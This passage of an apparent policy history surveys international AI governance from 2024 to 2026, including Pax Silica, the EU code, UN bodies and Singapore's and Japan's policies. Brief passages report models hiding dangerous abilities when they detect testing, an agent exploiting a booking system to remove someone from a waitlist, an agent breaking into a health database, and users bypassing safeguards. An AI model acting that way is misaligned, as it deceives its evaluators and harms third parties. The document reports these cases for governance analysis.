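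The dispute led to work on a new voluntary norm. Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. With an agreed scale, the company and the government might have settled that point before anyone lost access. Testing institutes in other countries could also use the scale, although American companies are writing it.

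Using access as leverage also encourages other countries to look for suppliers that Washington can't cut off. RUSI mentions a European Commission package on technological sovereignty and a plan by British companies for a national frontier model. Such projects take months to prepare, so the June order probably didn't cause them, but it strengthened the case for them. Another option is an open-weight model, which users can keep running whatever its developer's government decides. The best of these are Chinese, and nobody can update the safeguards on a copy already downloaded. A policy meant to control dangerous abilities may therefore move some foreign users to models that are harder to control.

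### Pax Silica

The United States has also built a group of partner countries called Pax Silica around the AI supply chain. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) gives the founding text. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed it on 12 December 2025. They agreed to cooperate on minerals, chips, data centres and frontier models, to reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers, and to protect sensitive technology. They also said they would try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. On 12 June 2026, the order against Anthropic cut off users in all six partner countries.

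Membership grew quickly anyway. The EU joined on 25 June 2026, during the suspension, hoping for secure supplies of chips and new business for European companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). On the same day, 35 economies supported a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They endorsed a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and planned to explore exporting AI technology together. They wrote that AI should be secure and trusted but did not mention testing, severe risks or incidents. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. That goes a little further than the statement's wording, because a government could support "pro-innovation" rules and still require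 safety tests.

The group's most detailed text on security is the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that all seven founders signed it, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

The signatories agreed that they want to protect critical infrastructure, such as ports, power supplies and communications, and sensitive technology, including software, components and manufacturing knowledge that could give an enemy a military or intelligence advantage. They also plan five working groups, including one on AI resilience, according to Maxwell (2026) in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*.

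The declaration is not a treaty and creates no tariffs or trade bans (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026), so its effect will depend on what each government does next. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists earlier complaints that the whole initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

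Pax Silica has attracted one serious proposal for verification. G42, the Abu Dhabi company with a detailed safety framework, offered to let partners see continuously where its American chips are and who is using them, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. Cryptographic records would replace occasional audits. These records could help show that nobody had diverted the chips to China, but not whether the models running on them were safe.

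Some people in partner countries expect harm rather than benefits from these programmes. The Philippines has agreed to host an industrial hub for Pax Silica that could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. Maxwell reports that more than 70 organisations have formed a network against the initiative, and that opponents expect the hub to strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

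### The European code of practice

In the EU, companies can follow a voluntary code to meet legal duties under the AI Act. The Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model there to document it and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that these extra duties apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act states its requirements in general terms, so independent experts wrote a more detailed code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

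A company that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and must find another way to show the EU's AI Office that it does. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Under the Act, these fines could be imposed from August 2026, a year after the duties began.

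The code's chapter on safety and security resembles the Seoul commitments but is more detailed, and developers report their test results to a regulator, the AI Office. A developer writes a safety framework and considers at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; help with cyber attacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. If a model contributes to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer has two days to send a first report.

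The AI Office can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. RUSI contrasts these published legal powers with the classified threshold in the American order of 2 June. But it reports that developers hesitate to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, and that the code does not define the "appropriate access" developers should give outside evaluators.

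Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Signatories are likely to apply the safety chapter outside Europe too, because a developer trains a model once and sells it in many countries. If it tests whether the model can help with biological weapons before releasing it in France, it already has the results when it releases the same model in Brazil. Protecting the weights from theft only in European data centres would also make little sense. Companies that reported under the Hiroshima code also said that European law influences how they govern AI.

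Companies can confine other measures to Europe, or keep a product out of it. Meta's Llama 4 licence denied people and companies based in the EU rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Signing the code also hasn't stopped companies from weakening their public commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had already signed, replaced its binding pledges to pause with recommendations. Mistral AI had also signed, but still had no published safety framework in June 2026.

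Mistral AI may have given the AI Office a framework that the public hasn't seen, since the code does not always require publication. Outsiders therefore can't easily compare what a company tells the AI Office with what it does elsewhere. As a result, the argument that the code has worldwide effects is based more on how developers build models than on direct observation of their conduct. The argument is strongest for pre-release testing and the security of model weights.

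### The Council of Europe's treaty

Europe has also produced a binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. A signature does not bind a state until it ratifies the treaty. The treaty takes effect only after five parties, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it had not taken effect by the end of 2025.

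States that ratify the treaty must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess its risks, and give people a way to challenge serious harm. The duties apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can apply the treaty's rules or take other measures with the same aim. National security activities are exempt. The parties will report to a conference of all parties, which cannot punish them.

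On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the treaty resembles the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, with high obligation but little precision or delegation. The voluntary EU code gives frontier developers much more guidance on how to test a model. The treaty's main advantage is that countries outside Europe can join it without adopting all of EU law.

### China's action plan and new organisation

Three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. China asked governments to build digital infrastructure, share the benefits of AI with poorer countries and support the United Nations as the main forum. On safety, it called for risk assessments, testing and evaluation systems, information sharing on threats and common technical standards. The plan sets no thresholds or deadlines and does not provide for an inspector.

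Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Its stated purposes were to promote cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate AI governance. It had no members or charter when Li announced it, and President Xi Jinping was still promoting the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. It could give developing countries a larger role than they have in the G7 or the OECD. China did not suggest that it should inspect AI developers, including Chinese ones.

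Training is the most practical part of China's offer. In 2024 the government promised ten AI workshops, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. This addresses the shortage of skills that stops many governments from applying norms. But the number of workshops doesn't show whether officials could evaluate a model afterwards, or whether they had the computers to do so.

Chinese influence also spreads through models that anyone can download. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. A government can adapt these models to local languages without Beijing's permission.

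Chinese experts have asked for more verification than their government's plan does. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Contributors came from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, SaferAI, Smart Africa (an alliance of African governments), the British standards body and Sri Lanka's cyber emergency team. They assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in testing or verification. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

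The study recommends that governments coordinate verification, so that others can check whether companies and states keep their safety commitments. It does not represent the position of any government or contributor. Chinese companies have not always kept such commitments. By the end of 2025, MiniMax, where two of the study's contributors work, had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

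### Three offers compared

The programmes differ most in how anyone can check what participants do.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks | Protect sensitive technology, avoid heavy regulation, choose American systems | Assess severe risks, secure models and report serious incidents | Support governance through the UN and cooperate across political blocs |
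| What it offers | Chips, advanced models, finance | Access to the European market and a recognised way to comply | Training, open-weight models, a role in a new organisation |
| How it checks | Export licences and controls on chips; voluntary model testing at home | Documents and evaluations demanded by the AI Office | No outside inspection |
| What it can withhold | Chips and access to closed models | Permission to sell, and money through fines | Training and future technology, but not models already downloaded |

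Only the European programme makes safety practice a condition of what it offers. Its reach depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe, and it gives other governments no right to see what developers send to EU regulators. The United States has the most leverage but has used it abroad mainly to protect technology. China asks the least of the countries it helps, so its offer is easy to accept but gives them little reason to change how they test or secure AI.

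American officials say that European rules burden innovation and fall heavily on American companies. The Commission replies that the Act applies to every company selling in the EU and that the code simplifies compliance. The rules do not depend on nationality, but most of the companies with models large enough to face the strictest duties are American.

The United States accuses China of using supply chains for political coercion, as Helberg did when presenting Pax Silica. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replies that AI belongs to all humanity and that governments should not form exclusive blocs around it. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, adds that cutting China out of supply chains would raise costs and slow development for everyone. Those costs are real, but they don't remove the concern about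 depending on a rival for critical minerals or chips. The June suspension made the American position harder to defend, because it showed allies that depending on the United States has risks too.

European governments have criticised both the United States and China. Macron objected to the order against Anthropic, and the EU joined Pax Silica, endorsing a text against overcapacity and unfair dumping, which are familiar complaints about Chinese industry. Washington justified the order on national security grounds, and its discussion of trusted partners at Evian was a partial concession to its allies. The Chinese newspaper was gentler towards Europe and listed European expertise in governance among the things a global AI industry needs.

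Many countries have avoided choosing between the American, European and Chinese programmes. Science and Technology Daily cites a September 2026 CSIS report that found middle powers were "joining everything". India co-hosted the Paris summit and signed the San Francisco Declaration, and the EU joined Pax Silica while keeping the AI Act. None of the non-binding texts excludes the others, so a government can sign several without changing how any company in its country tests or protects a model.

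## 2024 to 2026: the United Nations, the India summit and shared scientific assessments

Most governments did not help write the texts they could now sign. Seven countries wrote the Hiroshima code, 28 countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and the Network has ten members. According to UN Trade and Development, 118 countries, about three-fifths of the UN's membership and mostly developing, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) includes this figure, and its 40 experts also describe what these countries lack.

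Skilled staff are scarce almost everywhere, and even most rich countries have too few technical officials to keep up. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China had 15%. Governments can rent computers or models from abroad, but another government may then cut off their access, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026.

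Tests and training data cover only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 or more languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The UN panel also found that models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data. A test designed for English speakers may leave out the most likely local danger, such as a mobile-money scam in an East African language.

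Developing countries also wanted a say in the rules. Uruguay's delegate called for frameworks that guarantee their "fair inclusion", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The delegate was speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly.

### Two resolutions in 2024

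The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States proposed it after working on the text with more than 120 countries, and DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) reports 123 co-sponsors, including China. Members resolved to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI and to narrow the gap between countries with and without the technology. The American delegate said the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' summary, *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

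On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese proposal on AI capacity building with more than 140 co-sponsors, according to China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) encourages governments that can afford it to offer training, technical help, joint laboratories and technology transfers. It also calls for more languages in the data used to train large models. China has since offered workshops of the kind the resolution describes.

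The Assembly did not oblige donors to act. It set no sums or deadlines, and technology transfers are to take place "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner can refuse. Members also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, a phrase that China can quote against American limits on chip exports.

Neither resolution is binding. The American text gives more weight to safety and the Chinese text to capacity-building, but each covers both. Members adopted both resolutions without a vote, though that agreement lasted less than two years.

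### A panel and a dialogue

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments as part of the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on digital cooperation. Members took another eleven months to agree on the details, which they adopted by consensus in the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

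The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General holds an open call for candidates and recommends a list to the General Assembly, weighing expertise, region and gender. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. UN employees cannot serve, and every candidate must declare conflicts of interest. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the first list, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*.

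On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed everyone on the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States had demanded a recorded vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting no. The US delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reports that the United States also complained of the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. The Group of 77 had asked for a transparent, merit-based selection but welcomed the list, according to its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026).

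Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian member was too close to state institutions, including a large bank. Britain voted for the list but urged the new members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. The request was sensible, since readers who don't know the rules cannot tell why a finding was included or left out.

Despite the American vote, the panel has two members from the United States, as many as from China. Eight come from African countries. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

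The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and it cannot address military AI. Its only funding comes from existing UN resources and donations. The Assembly can reconsider the arrangement in the session that begins in September 2027, and the panel may have produced only two annual reports by then.

### The India AI Impact Summit

The United States endorsed a declaration on AI alongside China, Russia and Iran at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, nine days after voting against the panel. The summit was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in a developing country. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations signed, while EnterpriseAM gives 89 countries and two organisations. According to MeriTalk, an American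 site that covers government technology, Britain and the United States both signed after refusing to do so in Paris a year earlier.

The new text was easier to sign because it required so little. The signatories listed seven areas for cooperation, including economic growth, science, skills and wider access to AI resources. They made no concrete commitments and pointed instead to voluntary projects such as pooling research capacity. The day before the signing, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The United States evidently did not consider the declaration a form of governance, and that judgment seems right.

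Safety remained on the agenda as one of the seven areas, titled "secure and trusted AI". The signatories called such AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". Governments in New Delhi valued safety mainly because people will not adopt AI they distrust, whereas at Bletchley they had wanted it to prevent catastrophic harm. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference, although safety still came up in the discussions. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticizes the declaration for its "gaping silences".

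A separate set of commitments may be more useful for safety. Organisations and governments agreed to work together on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for evaluating AI in under-represented languages and cultures, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. A shortage of these resources left the Network with one person to mark every Telugu answer. But participants may choose their own tools and methods, so their results could be as hard to compare as the Network's first maths scores.

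### The panel's first report and the Geneva dialogue

The panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. The report's central finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and may hide a dangerous ability during the test.

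The panel found that access to AI brings little benefit without the means to use it. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. It saved thousands from blindness because a network of clinics already existed to treat them. Countries that depend on foreign models and computers may gain access to AI but lose control over standards and safeguards. The panel suggests building national or regional safety institutes, lending technical staff to regulators and adapting tests to local patterns of misuse.

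The panel also examined norms like those in this history. It found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and concluded that few are assessed for their real effects. Some have no means of measurement, and others count only inputs, such as money spent or training courses held. The panel therefore says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about how effective these instruments are, and warns that governance without measurement may become symbolic.

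António Guterres, the Secretary-General, told governments "do not wait" at the launch, according to UN News (2026). The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened the same day. Delegations came from 163 countries, and the more than 3,000 participants included over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The organisers held a separate session of almost three hours on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* contains the transcript.

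IT-Online, a South African news site, says the dialogue "gives every government an equal seat", but governments do not vote on rules there. The dialogue lasts two days, and its main written result is a summary by its two co-chairs, who in 2026 came from El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs saw agreement emerging on four points: AI offers large benefits if countries weigh them against the risks and build capacity as well as access; gaps in computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment; developers and governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout an AI system's life; and no government or company can govern AI alone.

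Civil society groups asked the co-chairs to include prohibitions on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI that increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, but none of the co-chairs' four points contains a prohibition. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an organisation of developing countries, called for financing and measurable progress. The co-chairs endorsed sustained investment, but their four points name no amount or donor. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, still considered the meeting a rare opportunity when other routes to cooperation were closing.

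Governments may have to negotiate wording in 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets the second meeting for 3 and 4 May in New York. Under the 2025 terms, the dialogue's co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Those consultations will be a better test of the dialogue than the Geneva meeting, because no delegation there had to accept wording it disliked.

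### Three scientific assessments

Before the UN panel was created, the governments at Bletchley had commissioned an international assessment of the science, the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) explains that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one adviser. The more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over the content, so a government's adviser could object to a passage but not remove it.

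The third assessment, the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sets out what researchers should study next (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Singapore's government organised it, and it followed a meeting in May. The contributors worked at companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and at testing institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. Unlike the Network and the Hiroshima reports, it brought together American and Chinese developers.

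| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel's report | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | More than 100 independent experts under one chair | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | More than 100 contributors from 13 countries |
| Subject | General-purpose AI: abilities, risks and safeguards | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Priorities for safety research, and managing AI agents |
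| Disagreement | The experts decide, whatever the governments' advisers think | Broad agreement; no member has to endorse every point | Concentrates on shared priorities and lists open problems |
| Limits on policy | Sums up evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations | Must not prescribe policy or cover military AI | Describes itself as "not a policy document" |

These limits leave some room for opinion. The UN panel assumes that the UN is the foremost forum for global risks of this size, a premise the United States rejects, and calls a UN platform for talks with developers "one promising option". The Singapore Consensus goes further and gives policy advice, though it leaves the choice of law to governments. It says that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better research will achieve little without stronger incentives and accountability.

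All three groups also had to decide how to handle conflicting evidence. On jobs, for example, the UN panel cites a study that found a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel reports both results and declines to draw a general conclusion. That is honest, but under the rule of "broad consensus" readers don't learn which members doubted which finding.

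The Singapore Consensus avoided many disputes by focusing on research into managing risk. It argues that such research often benefits every party with little loss of competitive advantage. If so, broad agreement on research is weak evidence that rivals would accept limits on their models. Still, a companion report on AI agents offers practical advice in ten principles, such as granting an agent only the permissions it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it.

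The assessments emphasize different things about biological weapons. The Singapore contributors warn that models now outperform experts with doctorates on some relevant tests, and that users can consistently bypass the safeguards. The UN panel agrees that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but says the extent of the danger is poorly understood. Both can be right, because a high test score means little without a risk model, and the Network's members had not agreed to require one.

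Agreement among the three is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. The UN panel also cites the International AI Safety Report as evidence, including for the panel's claim that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

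There is little evidence that governments have used these assessments. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the report was meant to inform the New Delhi summit. The summit's declaration came less than three weeks after the report and dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI, so any influence must have been slight. Officials from several countries and the EU AI Office contributed to the Singapore Consensus, which shows interest but not that governments have used it.

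Of the scientific assessments, the UN panel's left the clearest trace in a diplomatic text. The panel had argued that the divide between countries was about capacity and "not just about access", and the co-chairs in Geneva wrote of building "capacity, not access alone". But members of the General Assembly had already called for capacity building in 2024, so the panel probably lent authority to a view many diplomats already held.

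### Rules for all or rules by a few

Critics of universal bodies say they are slow and weak. The UN took 22 months to get from the decision to create a panel to its first report, while the Bletchley governments had an interim edition of their report in about six months. A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. In July the panel gave 45% as the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. In November Anthropic reported 74% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools during the test. The comparison is rough, but a reader relying on the July figure would have badly underestimated the newest models. But most of the UN's delay was diplomatic, and the panel can issue shorter briefs between reports.

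The more serious criticism is that these bodies are weak. The Assembly can only make recommendations, unlike the Security Council, which also took up AI in September 2026. The panel cannot require developers to share their test results. Most importantly, the United States, which has the most frontier developers, voted against it, and 117 votes from other countries cannot replace American consent to a norm on testing frontier models.

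Supporters of universal bodies reply that countries will not follow rules written by a few others. Zeng and colleagues argue for a framework centred on the UN because AI crosses borders and no country can constrain it alone or escape its effects. The Basel and FATF rules partly contradict the claim that countries will not follow rules written by a few, because small groups wrote them and most of the world adopted them. But the threat of market penalties helped both sets of rules spread.

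Governments face much less of that pressure to adopt AI norms. A ministry that dislikes American or European conditions can download a Chinese model. Governments outside the clubs will therefore follow safety norms mostly because they find them useful or fair, so their part in the drafting matters more than it did for bank capital rules. They also know things the drafters don't, such as how phone fraud works in Kenya.

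The reply is strongest for norms on security and everyday use, which almost every country has to apply, and weakest for tests before release, which depend on a few companies and their home governments. Universal backing also doesn't produce compliance by itself. The whole General Assembly endorsed the UN cyber norms, with no clear effect on how states behaved. Small groups will probably have to write and try out the tests, with other countries adapting them, as Kenya did when it wrote fraud tasks for the Network. The UN could help spread that work if someone funded it.

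## 2024 to 2026: how Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Kenya used shared guidance

Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Kenya all signed the Bletchley Declaration and helped found the Network, so each has reached endorsement, the first stage of uptake. At home, South Korea then passed a binding AI law, Japan passed one without penalties, and Singapore wrote voluntary tests, while Kenya has no AI law.

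Nobody can know what these governments would have done without the international texts. The best clues to the texts' influence are whether a national policy came before the norm it resembles and whether it copies the norm's wording.

### Singapore's voluntary tests

Singapore began writing tests for AI before the summits started. The AI Verify Foundation, a government subsidiary that sets AI standards with private companies, dates the first version of its AI Verify framework to 2022. Companies use it voluntarily to check a system against 11 principles, including safety and fairness. The foundation's parent, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has since added guidance on generative AI and, in January 2026, a framework for AI agents, both also voluntary.

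IMDA has matched its guidance to foreign texts so that companies don't have to do the same work twice. In October 2023 IMDA and NIST, the American standards agency, published a crosswalk, a table that matches parts of one framework to parts of another. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes it as a guide to using either framework to meet the other's criteria. For example, NIST (2023) pairs its first requirement, to have working policies on AI risk, with checks in nine of AI Verify's subject areas. A second crosswalk, NIST (2025), covers generative AI. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, Singapore has also mapped its checks to the Hiroshima code and ISO/IEC 42001.

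These tables save paperwork, but they match the frameworks by subject and don't compare how strict their requirements are. A company could pass one framework's security check and still lack the evidence the other requires.

There is some evidence that practice has changed. Between March and May 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations came from Singapore and eight other places, and included banks and healthcare providers. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check whether public-facing applications produced harmful content. They mostly wrote new test data for each application. The Network's July 2026 guidance is therefore less useful to a hospital or bank, because it is about running existing benchmarks. The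 17 organisations had volunteered, so they were probably more careful than most.

Singapore's work has also influenced the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose guidance refers evaluators to an IMDA starter kit for advice on fitting a test to a client's aims. For instance, an employer screening job applicants may mainly want to avoid missing good candidates or to avoid interviewing weak ones, and these aims call for different measures.

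On 14 October 2026, IMDA released a starter kit for testing AI agents. Testers use it to check an agent's result and how the agent reached it, including which tools it used, what information it read and whether it stayed within its permissions. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that IMDA's chief executive cited recent incidents, including one in which an agent told to book a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list.

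The same day, the foundation accredited its first five testing firms. Accreditation is free, lasts twelve months and is meant to help buyers who can't judge a tester's competence themselves. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that an assessment does not cover later changes to the system. An agent that passes in October may behave differently in December if its supplier has replaced the underlying model.

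Members of Singapore's Parliament have pressed the government on enforcement. In May 2026, one asked what would turn the framework for AI agents into enforceable standards. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information promised to keep monitoring and adjusting the framework but did not say what would prompt that change (MDDI, 2026). In July, it said that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but help regulators as they consider future policies (MDDI, 2026). The minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI with civil aviation, which relies on hundreds of standards and regulations, and said she expected AI to need something similar in time (AsiaOne, *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation*, 2026).

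In October, after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health database, Singapore's government said that its existing guidelines still applied but that it was reviewing how to strengthen them. Tan adds that no Singaporean agency had reported such an attack on its systems (*Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026).

Singapore has less influence over frontier models. On 12 June 2026, it signed a memorandum with Microsoft to explore ways of testing them (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). On the same day, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, which shows that a memorandum with a company can guarantee little.

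Singapore would almost certainly have had voluntary tests without Bletchley or the G7 code, because its tests predate both. The OECD Principles are older than AI Verify and may have shaped its contents, but the two later texts seem mainly to have affected how Singapore presents its tests to foreign companies.

### The ASEAN guide

Singapore has had more visible influence on its neighbours' guidance. In February 2024, ministers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) met in Singapore and endorsed a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which is voluntary and written for companies. It has the same four main parts as the Model AI Governance Framework that Singapore first published in 2019: how a company organises responsibility for AI, how far people take part in AI decisions, how the company manages data and models, and how it communicates with the people affected. In 2025 ASEAN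 added a guide to generative AI, which covers the same nine subjects as Singapore's 2024 framework.

The matching structure is strong evidence that Singapore shaped the text, but not that the guide has led any company in Laos or Cambodia to test anything. Singapore could write a detailed framework because it already had a specialist agency and companies able to comment on drafts. A neighbour without either can endorse the guide just as easily but will find it much harder to apply.

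### Japan's law without penalties

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in 2025. Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan* explains that the law has no penalties, but Article 16 allows the government to advise a company that breaks its duties and, if necessary, to publish the company's name. Some experts think legislators left out enforcement to avoid discouraging investment, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian research organisation. FATF's lists of countries also rely on publicity, but they probably work because banks act on them, and nobody has a similar duty to act when Japan's government publishes a company's name.

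The government's guidelines, issued in December 2025, are non-binding too, but they could still matter in court. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) suggests that following them may help protect a company from scrutiny of its directors' duties if something goes wrong. For example, if a company released a model without assessing its risks and customers lost money, shareholders could cite the guidelines as evidence of what a careful director would have done. The guidelines would then help define directors' existing legal duties.

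Japan has promoted the Hiroshima code abroad and also used it at home. Under Article 13 of the law, the government must prepare guidelines in line with international norms. Two ministries also publish AI Guidelines for Business, in which they ask companies working on advanced systems to follow the Hiroshima principles. According to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, the March 2026 version was the first to cover AI agents. Many Japanese organisations have filed Hiroshima reports, and some filers said that reporting had made their departments coordinate. The code has therefore reached the second stage in Japan and, in some companies, the third.

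Japan's Cabinet adopted its first national AI plan in December 2025 and had a second ready by July 2026. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) attributes the change to AI agents, which it says have made the risks considerably more complex and serious. Japan's AI Safety Institute is to recruit more technical staff, evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, and collect information from abroad on vulnerabilities and incidents. TIMEWELL reports that the first plan aimed to give the institute about 200 staff, roughly as many as Britain's. The government will also use frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own critical systems.

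The second plan's most useful promise is to create ways for ministries to use the institute's test results in their rules and guidelines. Japan could provide an example for the Network, which has not settled what a government should do with a bad result. But the plan is vague about how ministries would use the results, and none of its governance measures would let the institute hold back a release. The government also wants Japan to be "the most AI-friendly country in the world", which gives ministries a reason to interpret worrying results generously.

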